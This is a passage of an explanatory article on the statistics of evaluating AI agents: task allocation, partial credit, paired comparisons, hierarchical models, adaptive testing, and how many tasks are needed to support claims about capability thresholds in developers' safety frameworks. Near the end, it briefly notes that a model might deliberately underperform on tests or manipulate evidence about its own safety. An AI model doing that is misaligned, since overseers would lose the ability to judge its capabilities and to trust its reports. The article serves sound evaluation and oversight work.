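One more task in band h lowers this variance by about $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2$. Swapping a task in one band for a task in another stops helping once that reduction is the same in every band. This gives Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_hS_h}{\sum_k W_kS_k}$$

If tasks in band h cost $c_h$ each, the best numbers are instead proportional to $W_hS_h/\sqrt{c_h}$.

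In the 95-and-5 benchmark, the large tasks account for 84% of the value. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task, and that writing and timing a small task costs $2,000, while doing the same for a large one costs $20,000.

| Design | Small tasks | Large tasks | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 95 | 5 | $290,000 | 18.8 points |
| Neyman allocation of 100 tasks | 16 | 84 | $1.7 million | 5.0 points |
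| Best use of the original budget | 15 | 13 | $290,000 | 11.8 points |

A well-chosen set of 28 tasks gives a more precise score than the original 100 for the same money. The score still estimates the agent's share of the value in a population with 95 small tasks for every 5 large ones, because the shares of the small and large bands stay the same however many tasks the designer takes from each.

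The designer can't know $S_h$ before testing, since it depends on the agent's success probability, but a rough guess is good enough. For an agent that passes 80% of small tasks and 5% of large ones, the best split of 100 tasks is 26 small and 74 large, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 2.6 points for the 16–84 split.

Errors in the band shares matter more. That agent's expected score is 17% if large tasks hold 84% of the value and 27.5% if they hold 70%. The standard error doesn't include this uncertainty, so the designer needs good evidence about what share of the value is in large tasks.

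Stratification helps less when tasks count equally, but it still helps. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a 519-question benchmark for a data-analysis agent deployed at Meta. Predicting the full score from 200 randomly selected questions gave an average error of 1.79 points. Sorting the questions by difficulty, dividing them into 200 groups and taking the middle question from each reduced the error to 1.43. Random selection needed about 250 questions to do as well.

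The most useful tasks for estimating a time horizon are those near or beyond it. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that one task more or fewer could have changed the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, the 95% interval for an agent with a 16-hour horizon extends by a factor of 5.6 in each direction. The next table uses the same logistic curve, with a slope of 0.6, to show the effect of adding eight independent tasks.

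| Length of the eight new tasks | Interval extends by a factor of | Cost of timing one person on each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5.5 | $400 |
| 16 hours | 4.0 | $6,400 |
| 64 hours | 3.6 | $25,600 |

The 16-hour tasks provide most of the benefit of the 64-hour ones and are a quarter as long. But the calculation relies on the curve keeping its shape beyond 16 hours, which these shorter tasks can't test.

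### Partial credit for unfinished work

With partial credit, an agent earns part of the score for each milestone it reaches, such as a working database or a passing group of tests, so an agent that finishes nine-tenths of a 40-hour job no longer gets 0.

Partial credit reduces variance because results fall between the extremes. A score between 0 and 1 with an average of μ has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ), and reaches that maximum only if every result is 0 or 1. If results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for all-or-nothing results with the same average, so a third as many tasks give the same precision. The Bayesian method in *Don't Pass@k* gives an interval for any weighted rubric.

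However, average credit can be much higher than the completion rate. Suppose each task has five milestones in a fixed order, and the agent has an 80% chance of reaching each one once it has reached the one before. On average, it earns 54% of the credit but completes only 33% of the tasks.

An analyst might try to estimate the completion rate from the milestones by multiplying the pass rates of successive stages. Say 20 agents start a three-stage task, 12 reach the first milestone, 6 the second and 3 the end. The product is

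$$\frac{12}{20}\times\frac{6}{12}\times\frac{3}{6}=\frac{3}{20}$$

This is the ordinary pass rate, so the milestones have not made the score more precise. To gain precision, the analyst needs a further assumption, such as that all stages are equally hard.

That assumption helps most when completions are rare. If the agent has a 50% chance at each of five stages, it completes 3.1% of tasks. With one attempt at each of 20 tasks, the ordinary pass rate has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, and the agent completes no tasks in more than half of such tests. Pooling the stages reduces the standard error to 2.5 points, which the ordinary pass rate would need about 48 tasks to match.

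If the last stage is much harder than the others, the pooled estimate is too high. Suppose the agent has only a 10% chance of passing that stage, perhaps because all the components have to work together. The true completion rate falls to 0.6%, but the pooled estimate averages about 2.7%. Only one attempt in 16 reaches the last stage, so 20 tasks would provide little evidence of the problem.

Evaluators can collect more data on late stages by starting some attempts from a prepared checkpoint. This assumes that an agent does as well with someone else's clean files as with its own half-finished work. It's safer to report partial credit beside the completion rate, and to use it to predict completion only after checking that milestones do so on tasks agents sometimes finish.

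### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

The gain from testing two agents on the same tasks depends on how closely their results match. Let $V_A$ and $V_B$ be the variances of the two agents' results across tasks, and C the covariance between them, which is positive when they tend to pass the same tasks. The variance of the difference in scores is

$$\frac{V_A+V_B-2C}{n}$$

Suppose agents A and B each attempt 100 tasks once. Both pass 45 and both fail 35. Only A passes 15, and only B passes the remaining 5. A therefore scores 60% and B scores 50%.

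Here $V_A$ is 0.24, $V_B$ is 0.25 and C is 0.15, so the standard error of the difference is 4.4 points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from about 1.5 to 18.5 points. If the agents had attempted separate sets of 100 tasks, the standard error would be 7.0 points and the interval would include zero. With separate sets, each agent would need 258 tasks to match the paired precision.

Arawjo notes that unpaired data are uncommon in AI evaluation, so most evaluators already have the data for a paired analysis. *Don't Pass@k* recommends declaring a difference only when the two agents' intervals do not overlap, which ignores the pairing. In this example, the intervals overlap (about 50% to 70% for A and about 40% to 60% for B), so that rule would miss a difference that the paired analysis detects.

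Pairing also helps with weighted scores, because a large task that both agents pass or both fail adds nothing to the difference between their scores. But two agents that agree on all five large tasks in a benchmark could still disagree on up to 45% of other large tasks, by the same calculation as for five failures.

Pairing does not change the uncertainty about either agent's own level, so A's score is still 60% plus or minus 9.6 points. If the tasks are easier than real work, both scores are too high, and comparing them does not reveal the error.

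### Borrowing strength from other tasks and agents

An agent's pass rate on only five long tasks is very uncertain. A hierarchical model reduces that uncertainty by assuming that results in different groups of tasks are related. It moves each group's estimate towards the overall pattern, especially when the group has little data. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or borrowing strength.

In a simple version, the rest of the data suggest a success probability of $p_0$ for long tasks, and the model gives that suggestion as much weight as m extra tasks. If the agent passes s of n long tasks, the estimate is

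$$\frac{s+mp_0}{n+m}$$

Suppose the agent passes two of five long tasks. The next table shows how the estimate depends on what the model borrows.

| Information from elsewhere | Estimate for long tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (all success probabilities equally plausible) | 43% | 12% to 78% |
| Suggests 70%, worth 10 tasks | 60% | 35% to 82% |
| Suggests 70%, worth 20 tasks | 64% | 45% to 81% |
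| Suggests 30%, worth 20 tasks | 32% | 16% to 51% |

Borrowing narrows the interval by up to half, but the estimates in the last two rows are very different even though both use the same five results. With 20 passes in 50 long tasks, the same two assumptions would give 49% and 37%, so the choice between them matters much less when there is more data.

A full hierarchical model estimates how much information to borrow across groups, based on how much the groups differ. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduces software for this from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. The analyst describes how attempts are nested within tasks and tasks within domains, and chooses a prior for each unknown quantity. A prior describes which values are plausible before any results come in. The software then estimates all the levels together.

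In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers coding and reasoning questions. The prior for the spread between the two domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which is only about 2.5 percentage points near a 50% success rate. The 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers easily outweighed the prior, and the estimated success rates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning.

A spread fixed at 0.1 would give the rest of the data about as much weight as 400 long tasks, so five long tasks could not override it. Luettgau and colleagues use the same scale for differences between difficulty levels when they analyse GAIA, a test of general assistants. On a benchmark with only a handful of long tasks, the result under that setting would mostly reflect the assumption that long tasks are like the others.

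Luettgau and colleagues respond to the general worry about priors by arguing that readers can at least criticize an assumption that is stated. They also recommend checking what results the priors imply before fitting the model. That is reasonable, but readers can judge how the priors affect results on long tasks only if the evaluator also publishes results under other plausible priors.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with other methods on an agent benchmark. With the hierarchical models, the estimated effect of extra reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than with a bootstrap over groups. This stability is useful, but it doesn't prove the estimate is accurate, because a strong but mistaken prior would also keep it stable.

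Item-response models also use data from other agents, so a new agent's results on medium-length tasks can predict how it will do on long ones. However, if no earlier agent has passed any of the longest tasks, the data show only that those tasks are hard, and the estimate of how hard they are comes from the prior.

Predictions for long tasks also depend on the assumed curve. In the AXRP interview, Rein describes an analysis by Toby Ord in which agents have a constant chance of a fatal error for each hour of human work. The table compares that model with a logistic curve of slope 1 for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

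| Human time | Success, logistic curve | Success, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 80% | 84% |
| 6 hours | 67% | 71% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 16% | 2.5% |

The curves stay within 5 points of each other on all tasks shorter than 12 hours, so it would take hundreds of those tasks to tell them apart. At 64 hours, one curve's prediction is six times the other's. METR found that the logistic curve fitted its data better, although Rein is unsure how much weight to give a better fit relative to the simplicity of a constant failure rate. Nguyen and Fithian, who use flexible curves to make the same kind of extrapolation, recommend publishing diagnostic plots with every time horizon, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

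### Running only some of the tasks

Evaluators can save money on an existing benchmark by running only the most informative tasks. Ndzomga tested this on eight agent benchmarks with a rule that keeps only the tasks passed by 30% to 70% of earlier agents. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of the benchmarks. On the eighth, SciCode, only four tasks qualified, too few for the rule to work.

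The ranking of agents hardly changed. Ndzomga compared each ranking with the full benchmark's using a rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order. The rule averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87, whereas random selection sometimes fell to 0.54. Choosing the hardest tasks did worst on average, at 0.64, because tasks that every agent fails don't help rank the agents.

The rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or above in every test, but predictions of the full score were much less reliable. With the best selection method for each benchmark, these predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores when one agent at a time was new, but only 54% when a random fifth of the agents were new. Ndzomga therefore warns against using the method to make absolute claims about capability.

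An agent's score on only the medium-difficulty tasks can differ from its full score. Suppose a benchmark has 40 easy tasks, 20 medium ones and 40 hard ones, and two new agents both pass every easy and medium task. One fails all the hard tasks and the other passes half of them, so their full scores are 60% and 80%, but both score 100% on the medium tasks. The medium tasks therefore can't rank the two agents either. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark again after a large jump in capability like this.

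The savings are also modest compared with the cost of new long tasks, at about $447 per agent across six benchmarks. Using the rule first requires results from at least five to ten agents on every task.

Adaptive testing chooses tasks during the evaluation. After each result, the program updates its estimate of the agent's ability, then picks the task that should add the most information, typically one the agent has about a 50% chance of solving. At the end, it predicts the results on the tasks it skipped.

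She and Lin found that an adaptive test of 200 questions estimated the full score of Meta's agent with an average error of 1.03 points, compared with 1.79 for random selection. The best version modeled each run as having several abilities instead of one. Meta still deployed a fixed subset stratified by difficulty, because it was simpler to operate and let developers compare results on the same questions over time. The subset also worked on five other families of agents without adjustment.

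Those errors measure the distance from the full benchmark's score, which is itself uncertain, so adaptive testing can approach the full benchmark's precision but not exceed it. As an estimate of performance on similar questions in general, a score near 50% on all 519 questions has a standard error of 2.2 points. Predicting that score from 200 adaptively chosen questions raises the standard error to about 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 for a random sample of 200.

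She and Lin did not test decisions at a threshold, such as whether a new version is good enough to release, and they name this as a gap. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) raises another limitation. Adaptive methods usually need tasks of known difficulty, which may not exist for new or safety-critical work. The paper's own method doesn't need to know task difficulty and stops making attempts once the results are precise enough. This saves running costs but doesn't make up for a shortage of tasks.

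### Leaderboards and absolute claims

A leaderboard benefits most from paired comparisons and task selection. Its operator can run new agents on the medium-difficulty tasks, publish intervals for the differences between agents, and run the full benchmark every few months or after a large jump in scores. Partial credit can help separate agents that rarely finish a task, as long as the leaderboard labels it as progress rather than completion.

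To support a claim about an absolute level, an evaluator should first spend money on independent tasks in the bands that carry most of the weight. A hierarchical or item-response model can then add precision, but the evaluator should also publish the pass rate and interval from the long tasks alone. If those tasks give an interval of 12% to 78% and the model gives 45% to 81%, readers can see that the model's assumptions raised the lower bound.

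Some safety claims compare a new agent with one already in use. To show that the new agent is no more capable, an evaluator can test both on the same long tasks and report the upper end of the interval for the paired difference in their scores. This needs fewer tasks than measuring the new agent's capability on its own, but it is only as reassuring as the evidence that the older agent is safe.

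## How many tasks does a capability-threshold claim need?

Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which an AI system needs stronger safeguards. An evaluator needs about 59 independent tasks with no successes to show that an agent's success rate on a set of dangerous tasks is below 5%. Showing that the rate is above 50% takes about 15 tasks if the true rate is 80%, and about 150 if it is 60%. Anthropic and OpenAI don't commit to numbers like these, and they also base their threshold decisions on other kinds of evidence.

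### What the frameworks ask for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, describes each threshold in words. One covers AI that could replace the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Another covers AI that could do the work of all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or that doubles the pace of AI progress. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that its systems will neither cause a catastrophe nor make one significantly more likely.

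Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, including its evaluations and their results. Neither the thresholds nor the rules for these reports include a minimum number of tasks, a confidence level or an acceptable error rate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

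OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two capability levels. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open up new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the framework does not describe the capability evaluations in detail.

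### What system cards report

A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, covers two weapons thresholds. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon (CB-1) but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one (CB-2). In the summary, Anthropic says it holds this judgement "with some uncertainty" but gives no number.

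*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise Anthropic ran for the next model, Mythos 5.2, with one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

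If the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario gave independent answers, the 95% interval for 13 out of 16 is 57% to 93%. At least some of them worked in teams, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

The feasibility result matters more for CB-2. Even if all 32 participants had written separate reports, finding no highly feasible ones would still be compatible with a chance as high as 9% of producing one. With fewer reports, that bound would be higher. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but wants to know what score would have crossed the threshold.

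In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set an upper bound on the model's capabilities from testing alone. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to automate multi-week frontier research projects fully and reliably, because it also had background trends and some information from Anthropic.

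### Two claims with different costs

"The model is below the threshold" and "the model is above the threshold" are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. If an agent passes two of five tasks, the exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from 5% to 85%. That result cannot show whether the rate is above or below 50%.

A false claim that a model is below a threshold can lead a developer to release it without safeguards it needs, which for a weapons threshold could result in many deaths. A false claim that the model is above the threshold leads to unnecessary safeguards, delays and refusals. For example, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters and accepts that they will block some harmless requests.

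False alarms can also reduce safety, though that doesn't make the two errors equally bad. Extra caution could lead a developer to pause, and Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

The costs determine how much evidence should trigger action. Let $C_m$ be the cost of missing a dangerous model and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Acting has the lower expected cost when the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds

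$$\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}$$

If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that the model is above the threshold reaches 10%. Waiting for proof would only make sense if false alarms were far worse than misses.

### Showing that a success rate is low

The upper bound worked out earlier for five failed tasks can be calculated for any number of independent ones.

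| Independent tasks, all failed | Upper bound on success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The acceptable success rate depends on the danger. An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once if the success rate is 5%, and an 18% chance if it is 1%. A low success rate is less reassuring when attempts take little money or effort and the attacker can tell which one worked.

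A rule that allows no successes also raises many false alarms. An agent with a true success rate of 1% is well below a 5% threshold, but it gets through 59 tasks without a success only 55% of the time. With more tasks, the developer can allow a few successes.

| Successes allowed | Tasks needed to bound the rate at 5% | Chance that an agent with a 1% rate qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
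| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The developer has to choose a row before testing. If it starts with 59 tasks, sees one success and then adds 34 more, it has two chances to clear the model, and the risk of wrongly clearing a dangerous one rises above 5%.

Frequent releases raise the risk of a mistake in the same way. METR published evaluations of Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, and three models with two thresholds each make six decisions. If each decision has a 5% chance of clearing a model that is exactly at the threshold, the chance of at least one mistake in six such decisions is 26%. Keeping the total risk at 5% would take 93 failures in a row for each decision, instead of 59.

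As before, repeated attempts at the same task do not count as extra tasks.

### Showing that a success rate is high

To show that an agent's rate is above a threshold, the evaluator needs to limit two risks. One is claiming that the rate is above the threshold when it is exactly at the threshold. The other is failing to make that claim when the rate is above it. The power of the test is the chance of making the claim when it is true.

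Let $p_0$ be the threshold rate and $p_1$ the agent's true rate. With a 5% risk of a false claim and 80% power, the normal curve gives

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

where 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. The denominator matters most, because halving the distance from the threshold roughly quadruples the number of tasks.

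| True success rate | Tasks needed to show it is above 50% |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 15 |
| 70% | about 37 |
| 60% | about 150 |
| 55% | about 620 |

The normal approximation slightly underestimates the number of tasks needed when the sample is small. For a true rate of 80%, an exact calculation gives 18 tasks, of which the agent must pass at least 13. For a true rate of 60%, the approximation is close enough.

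A developer can't know the true rate before testing, so it should use enough tasks to detect the smallest difference that would matter. If an agent at 60% needs much stronger safeguards than one at 50%, 15 tasks are too few, because the test would usually fail to distinguish the two. An inconclusive result would therefore be weak evidence that an agent is below 60%.

Skewed weights and related tasks raise all of these numbers. A rough correction is to multiply them by the design effect.

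| Benchmark | Design effect | Rate below 5%, no successes | Rate above 50%, truth 60% | Rate above 50%, truth 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent tasks | 1 | 59 | 150 | 15 |
| Families of five, correlation 0.3 | 2.2 | 130 | 340 | 33 |
| Remote Labor Index, weighted by dollars | 10 | 590 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 95 small tasks for every 5 large ones | 14 | 830 | 2,200 | 210 |

The last two rows assume that success is unrelated to value. When a threshold concerns only the hardest work, leaving out the small tasks is cheaper. In the 95-and-5 case, 59 large tasks can bound the success rate on large tasks at 5%, without hundreds of small ones. At the earlier assumed price of $20,000 per large task, those 59 would cost about $1.2 million. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 large tasks and about $6 million.

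### Why a 99% horizon needs hundreds of tasks

Some work is worth handing to an agent only if the agent almost never fails. An agent's 99% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time. In its January note, METR estimated that measuring this horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths.

This is close to the 299 tasks in the zero-success table, because failures are now the rare event. If an agent passes all 299, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. But an agent with a true success rate of 99.5% would pass them all only 22% of the time. An agent that passes 297 of 300 has an observed success rate of 99%, with an interval from about 97.1% to 99.7%. So 300 tasks per band is roughly a minimum.

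With five bands, the benchmark would need about 1,500 tasks, compared with the 228 in Time Horizon 1.1.

The tasks also have to be almost free of mistakes. METR says far fewer than 1% can have faulty scoring. If 2% of tasks are impossible to pass, even a perfect agent scores 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon is zero. Adding more tasks with the same fault rate would make that wrong estimate more precise. The tasks should also be varied, because 300 similar tasks might not include the kind of problem that makes the agent fail in real use.

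### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

In November 2026, Anthropic had to make a decision about a threshold, and counting passed tasks could not settle it. Under its policy, AI research counts as dramatically accelerated if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, and if automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The earlier rates used for comparison include the fastest that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

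Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. In the policy's example, larger computers and better algorithms together used to multiply effective computing power by 9 each year. Twice that rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) each year.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) calls this range a confidence interval, but Bot Mutiny presents it as a judgement.

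METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, a range also noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

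All three ranges include 2. If we treat the statistical interval as a rough probability distribution, the true figure has about a 40% chance of being above 2. Under the cost rule, Anthropic should then act unless a false alarm is at least two-thirds as bad as missing a real acceleration.

If the true figure were 1.9, METR would have to cut the error to about a sixth of its present size to say with 95% confidence that the figure was below 2. Under the square-root rule, that would take about 40 times as much data.

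Writing more tasks would not supply that data, because the estimate depends on how quickly scores rise from one model to the next. If models arrive at a steady pace, the error in a trend shrinks in proportion to $T^{-3/2}$, where T is the length of the period, which is faster than under the square-root rule. Even so, the period since October 2025 would have to be about 3.4 times as long, or more than three years in total. The error in the earlier baseline wouldn't shrink, and progress might not stay at the same rate for that long.

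In its public August risk report, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and called exceeding 2 plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in it implied a factor of 1.97. Although this is below 2, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

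METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15 (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's later report that Anthropic had crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

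Anthropic's position changed quickly. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The next day, Zinner reports, Anthropic said in a filing that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

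The two November statements are compatible because the card covers one model, while the filing describes a trend. The policy allows a decision based on expected progress, which avoids waiting years for a narrower interval. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Zinner notes that the filing does not say which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence METR found most informative.

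### When the interval crosses the threshold

An interval on both sides of a threshold supports a limited statement. The table uses the threshold of twice the earlier rate.

| 95% interval | What the developer can say |
|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.8 | Progress is below the threshold |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | Progress may or may not have crossed the threshold |
| 2.2 to 3.1 | Progress is above the threshold |

In the middle case, "we have no proof that we crossed the threshold" is accurate but misleading, because the developer also has no proof that it stayed below. "Our best estimate is 1.9" is accurate only if the developer reports the interval with it.

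In that case, a precautionary rule requires safeguards unless the evidence rules out the dangerous capability. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI did not have to prove that Astra had the capability.

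The choice of rule also affects how much testing a developer has reason to do. Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate and the agent's true rate is 1%. With 20 tasks, the developer can't rule out 10%, because even if the agent fails them all, its true rate could be as high as 14%. Failing all 29 tasks in a larger test would rule out 10%, and this agent has a 75% chance of doing so. Under a precautionary rule, the developer therefore has a reason to run the nine extra tasks. If safeguards are required only after proof that the agent is above the threshold, a small, imprecise test benefits the developer.

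A developer can also handle uncertainty with a safety margin, setting an alert level far enough below the real threshold that an agent at the threshold will almost always trigger it. For a threshold of 50%, the table shows alert levels that catch about 95% of such agents.

| Tasks | Passes that trigger the alert | Chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 58% |
| 100 | 42 | about 9% |
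| 400 | 184 | less than 0.1% |

With few tasks, the margin has to be so wide that most agents at 35% also set off the alert. More tasks allow a narrower margin, which reduces false alarms without making a dangerous agent more likely to go unnoticed.

The margin should also cover progress between evaluations. Anthropic's risk reports are three to six months apart. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. A developer worried about a 40-hour horizon would then need an alert at about 22 hours if it tests quarterly, or 13 hours if it tests twice a year, before allowing for error in the estimate.

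Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has alert thresholds for the same purpose. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to account for errors such as underestimating a model's abilities, but lets the developer decide how large it should be.

### Errors that more tasks cannot fix

Developers don't decide whether a model has crossed a threshold by counting passes, so these calculations may seem beside the point. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and earlier trends. It used its own tests on a few tasks only to supplement this evidence. In its summary for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) likewise combined a strong result on one task with information from Anthropic, and concluded that the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research.

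An expert who reads an agent's work can learn things that a pass rate doesn't measure. For example, METR saw Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Seeing such a weakness in even a handful of attempts can be good evidence that the agent cannot run a research project.

Measurement errors may also be larger than sampling error. A test can understate an agent's ability through weak elicitation, when evaluators don't find the prompts, tools or computing budget it needs to perform its best. A model might also underperform deliberately, which OpenAI lists as a research area, and Anthropic warns that capable AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety. Observing hundreds more failures would not reveal either problem.

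Weak elicitation and scorers that reject good work both loosen the upper bound on an agent's true success rate. Suppose an agent that can do a task has only a 50% chance of showing it in the test. Then 59 failures bound the true success rate at 10% instead of 5%, and a 5% bound takes 119 failures. If the test never brings out the ability, no number of failures gives a bound.

Scorers can also pass agents that did not succeed. In Zhu and colleagues' 2025 audit of ten agent benchmarks, an agent that did nothing scored 38% on an airline customer-service test. Some of the requests were impossible, and the scorer counted an unchanged database as success. With enough such tasks, an evaluator could show that this agent's score is above 30%, but the score still wouldn't measure ability.

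Sometimes the scorer works but measures the wrong thing. METR reported in 2025 that an agent's code passed automated tests on 38% of 18 real programming tasks, but that none of it was ready to merge into the project. The 95% interval for the pass rate runs from about 20% to 61%. A software team would care about the rate of mergeable code. With no mergeable code in 18 tasks, the upper bound on that rate is about 15%, which is below the whole interval for the pass rate.

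A simple formula shows when more tasks stop helping. If the measurement has a bias of b, the typical total error is

$$\sqrt{b^2+\text{SE}^2}$$

where SE is the standard error from sampling. With a bias of 10 points and a pass rate near 50%, the total error is 15 points with 20 tasks, 11.2 with 100 and 10.3 with 400. After the first hundred tasks, the evaluator should spend money on better elicitation and scoring instead.

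Many kinds of evidence help only if their errors differ. If the errors of 212 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all test well-specified tasks with the same elicitation, the benchmarks would together provide about as much information as two independent ones. An evaluator could therefore learn more from adding an interview or an expert review than from adding another 200 benchmarks of the same type.

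Other kinds of evidence have sampling errors too. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey about the use of models provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

### Stating the sampling error in advance

Developers need to account for sampling error even when other errors are larger. A developer can rarely say by how many points weak elicitation lowered a score, but it can calculate the sampling error before any agent runs, using the number of tasks, their weights and their families. This gives a minimum for the total uncertainty. If five failures cannot rule out a 45% success rate even with perfect elicitation and scoring, flaws in either can only weaken the claim.

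A developer can also use sampling to bound some measurement errors. Reviewers could check a random sample of attempts that the scorer rejected. If they examine 59 from different tasks and find no real successes, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the rejected attempts deserved to pass. They can check accepted attempts the same way. Sampling can't show how much better elicitation would raise the score, though, because nobody can sample prompts and tools that no one has thought of. The developer can only describe what it tried and how much the score improved.

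Writing the rule down beforehand would answer Mowshowitz's question about what result triggers a threshold. Suppose a developer decides that an agent needs stronger safeguards if it can complete 5% of a certain kind of month-long research project. Before testing, the developer could commit to running 124 independent projects and adding the safeguards if the agent completes three or more. It could also name who will check the scoring and list the other evidence that would lead it to add safeguards even after a low score.

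Few developers could afford 124 month-long projects. A developer that can pay for only 20 should say before testing that the agent's success rate could be as high as 14% even if it fails all 20, and that any claim of a rate below 5% will have to rest on other evidence.
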